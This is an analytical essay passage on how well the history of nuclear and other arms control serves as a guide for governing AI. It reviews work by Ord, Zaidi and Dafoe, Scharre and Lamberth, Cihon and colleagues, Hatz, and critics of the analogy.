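Five powers tried to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, so Ord could compare their attempts. He graded each step by how long it took, how many programmes failed at it and the details of each attempt. A step was "easy" if almost every major power could do it in under a year, and "medium" if some powers failed at it or were delayed by years. A "hard" step took the best people in the world about a year. An "extreme" step took many years of worldwide research or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

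Comparing countries' bomb programmes corrects false impressions that come from studying only one. A historian who studied only the United States might think that any major power could easily get enough uranium, but the Soviet Union and Japan were short of it. They might also think that physicists needed years to see that a bomb requires fast neutrons, but British and Soviet physicists worked this out independently.

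Counting failures can still make a technology look harder to build than it is. American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on centrifuges during the war, but small American and Soviet teams got them to work afterwards using engineering techniques that already existed. Ord thinks the wartime teams had settled on a basic design too quickly and then only tinkered with it. Three programmes may therefore fail because they share a bad idea, in which case their failures are not three separate signs that the task is hard.

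Ord's comparison is also about building the bomb rather than controlling it. There were not five separate attempts at international control to compare, so he can be more confident about which technical steps were difficult than Zaidi and Dafoe can be about whether control was possible. Still, he tells readers to treat the history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map. In 2022 he hoped AI would escape the arms-race dynamic of the 1940s, because the world was not on the brink of total war and AI is not a weapon. That hope looks optimistic given American policy since 2025.

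### Eleven differences

Zaidi and Dafoe list eleven ways in which the nuclear case is a poor guide to AI. Seven concern the technology and four the historical moment. They do not say which lessons each difference damages, but the list can be sorted that way. Four differences mainly make AI harder to control:

- Companies lead AI development, whereas states ran and paid for early nuclear technology.
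- Knowledge of AI is international and largely public, whereas states guarded nuclear technology closely.
- AI is already in use around the world, is worth a great deal of money and is easier for newcomers to enter.
- States can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside, and can control nuclear supplies without disrupting much other industry.

Four mainly weaken the will to seek control:

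- Anyone can see why a bomb is dangerous, whereas the accident risks of AI are subtle, depend on theory or sound fantastic.
- Nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious plateau.
- The bomb arrived at the end of a war that most people saw as a catastrophe.
- The world had seen the bomb destroy cities before governments discussed controlling it.

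The remaining three do neither:

- AI accidents are probably harder to prevent than nuclear ones, because AI systems are complex and adapt. This is a reason to want control more.
- The powers that negotiated in 1946 had just been allies, but their political and economic systems were incompatible, and Zaidi and Dafoe think their interests clashed more directly than those of today's great powers.
- Today's great powers know more about one another and have more culture in common.

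Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 view of relations between the great powers now looks too hopeful. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), nuclear-armed states are responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, and this year's conference to review the NPT ended without an agreed document. Zaidi and Dafoe's point about information has held up better, since satellites can now photograph large data centres.

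The differences that make AI harder to control also make nuclear institutions harder to copy, especially because AI has no exact counterpart to fissile material. The differences in political will cast doubt on the lesson that a shock can turn a radical plan into official policy. Neither set of differences much weakens the lessons about how officials behave, such as those about secrecy.

Counting differences is a poor way to judge the analogy, because a difference can also strengthen a lesson. Ord's warning not to rely on keeping a lead comes from the spying at Los Alamos. Most companies guard their secrets less strictly than the army did there, so the warning applies more strongly to them.

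### Counting successes and failures

Researchers who don't want to rely on a single case can study many. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) lists 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The paper counts an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used.

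| Period | Attempts | Succeeded, wholly or mostly | Failed or short-lived | Worked, then collapsed | Mixed, overtaken or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1868 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1868–1936 | 12 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Cold War | 20 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After the Cold War | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 9 | 3 | 7 |

Excluding the three ancient laws whose effects are unknown, 25 of 41 attempts (61%) succeeded. That rate is much higher than most people would guess, but it overstates how well arms control has worked. The list omits the Baruch Plan, even though it includes a proposed submarine ban that states never ratified. Attempts to restrict poison and chemical weapons account for six of the 41 entries and five of the successes, and they are hardly independent, since Scharre and Lamberth stress that new bans build on old ones. Other successes, such as the bans on weapons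 on the moon and in Antarctica, required states to give up little. Limits on nuclear launchers also count as a success, but the last of them has since expired.

The result also depends on how success is defined. The superpowers' talks on anti-satellite weapons ended without an agreement, so they were a failure if success means a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth count the episode as a success because both sides still refrained from deploying the weapons.

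Some researchers think the closest parallel to AI is the period around 1900, when armies were turning industrial technology into weapons. Engines and chemistry were useful everywhere, as AI is, and governments tried to restrict particular military products made with them. The leading military powers met to discuss arms control in seventeen different years between 1874 and 1938. Only five of the twelve attempts from the period succeeded, including the withdrawal of a German bayonet with a saw edge, so the odds are worse if this is the right comparison.

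The reasons past arms control efforts failed are more useful than the number that failed. Submarines were supposed to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of the survey, explains that Germany at first tried to obey this rule in the First World War, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. The 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed.

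Rules on submarines and bombers failed, although governments could easily define both weapons, because they allowed the weapons and restricted how armed forces used them. Those limits did not survive the war. Scharre and Lamberth's survey includes three cases in which states regulated the use of a weapon they otherwise allowed, of which two failed and one had mixed results. Three is a small number, but the results fit a mechanism that historians can see in the individual cases.

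Nobody expects armies to give up AI altogether. Scharre and Lamberth compare that to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". This makes arms control harder for AI, because any agreement will have to permit some uses and forbid others. Scharre and Lamberth see more promise in narrow bans with a clear line, like the ban on blinding lasers, and in limits on things outsiders can see. For example, states worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run.

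### Other technologies

Whether another technology would be a better guide than the bomb depends on the question. Biological weapons are closer to AI in several ways. Small laboratories can work on them, the same research serves medicine, and a pathogen can be copied, much like a model's weights. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspection body. Scharre and Lamberth call it generally successful with some exceptions, but that is too favorable given the scale of Soviet cheating. The convention is probably the best case for studying what happens when states ban something without being able to check compliance.

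Chemical weapons are a better case for studying inspections of private industry, since inspectors under the 1993 convention visit commercial plants. But states had less to lose by giving up chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth observe that states have mostly given them up but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful. Military AI looks more like nuclear weapons in this respect. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws on nuclear, chemical and biological agreements, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a treaty's design from the value of the weapon.

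Klyman and Piliero recommend cases in which states restricted behaviour because they could not restrict a capability. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking, though neither could stop the other from learning to hack. Under a Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, the American and Soviet navies had to announce dangerous manoeuvres in advance, and Klyman and Piliero suggest that states could announce large AI training runs in the same way. States can readily make such promises because compliance is hard to check. American officials later accused China of breaking the 2015 promise.

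Aviation, which Zaidi and Dafoe rank second, may be the best historical comparison for a technology that companies build and sell. Schemes from the 1920s to the 1940s to put aircraft under international control failed, but states did agree on common technical rules for civil aviation.

A historical case can be useful without involving a dangerous technology. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether the world needs one central body for AI or can manage with many, and they drew mainly on the history of trade and environmental agreements to answer. Maas had published his study of nuclear arms control only the year before, so he evidently saw that this question called for other cases.

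Historical examples show that both central and separate bodies have drawbacks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Separate bodies are often quicker, but they can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments needed decades to correct this. Governments also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later withdrew.

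Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than a patchwork of separate ones, but that getting stuck with a bad central body could be worse. They add that structure may not be the real problem. The World Trade Organization is strong partly because the United States backed it, and states with a technological lead have usually opposed limits on their own advantage. A study of nuclear weapons leads to much the same conclusion. Because the two bodies of evidence have so little in common, they are more convincing together than either is alone.

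More recent work also chooses cases to fit the question. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses nuclear and biological treaties because they address dangers on the same scale as AI's, and environmental treaties because they require states to give up economic benefits. It also examines how such agreements end, and finds that none of those it surveyed specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse, a pattern that studying a single treaty could not have revealed.

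*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends relying mainly on nuclear precedents. It argues that the risks are comparable, that nuclear arms control provides the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify, and that people in AI already have intuitions about deterrence. The record of agreements is a strong reason. Familiarity with deterrence only explains why the comparison persuades people, and it could make them less careful.

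### The 2025 review

Hatz tried to find out what all this work has achieved. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear field. She found more in the reference lists of those works. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations.

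The 43 that remained address four problems. Some study how a transformative technology emerges and how societies first try to govern it. Others deal with international security, or with international institutions and agreements. The newest group covers safety regulation within a country. It draws on the rules for nuclear power stations, which require an operator to show that certain risks are below a set limit, and on nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps the damages and requires insurance.

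This last group, which Hatz finds quite optimistic, has better evidence than the others. Many countries have run reactors for decades and recorded their accidents and near misses, so researchers have far more to compare than one negotiation in 1946. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was for nuclear weapons.

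Hatz concludes that the analogy is clearly useful to scholars, and that its usefulness mostly doesn't depend on AI being like nuclear weapons. But her selection method favoured this result, because a researcher who considered nuclear weapons and then chose to study aviation would not normally appear in the sample. The 43 works also provide fewer than 43 independent pieces of evidence, since many of them examine the same few episodes.

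### Arguments against the analogy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in their AI Frontiers essay. They argue that AI lacks a controllable input and becomes useful gradually, and they stress that it is a general-purpose technology. AI has uses in every industry, most of them unrelated to war, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and arguments about it are hard to separate from arguments about weapons. They think the comparison makes people expect too much from efforts to stop models from spreading, and that designing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work.

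Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that comparing AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It suggests nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war, as a better comparison.

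Hatz replies that a poor template can still be useful in three ways. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe exactly how AI differs. It also provides warnings about what won't work, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments have seriously considered such things before. Studying the IAEA, for example, can help even someone who would never copy it ask what inspectors would count, how large a loss would be a failure, and who they would report it to. Finding that AI has no equivalent of a significant quantity of plutonium would also teach that person something about AI.

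Hatz's defence answers the charge that the comparison is worthless, but not the charge that it misleads people in power. A minister may treat the IAEA as a blueprint even if scholars treat it only as a list of questions. The defence is also a little too accommodating, because if similarities and differences both teach lessons, nothing could count against the analogy.

A stricter test is whether researchers learned something from the history that they would probably have missed by studying AI alone. The comparison between chips and uranium does badly on this test, because researchers had already singled out chips by studying how developers train models. The staging problem does better, because people drafting an AI treaty might easily focus on what each side eventually gives up, and the Baruch Plan shows why they should also consider who is exposed halfway through.

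Horowitz and Kahn also argue from precedent, so their own proposals should face the same test. One of their models is the US Food and Drug Administration, which can require trials before a medicine goes on sale because each medicine has a few stated uses. They acknowledge that AI is much more general than that.
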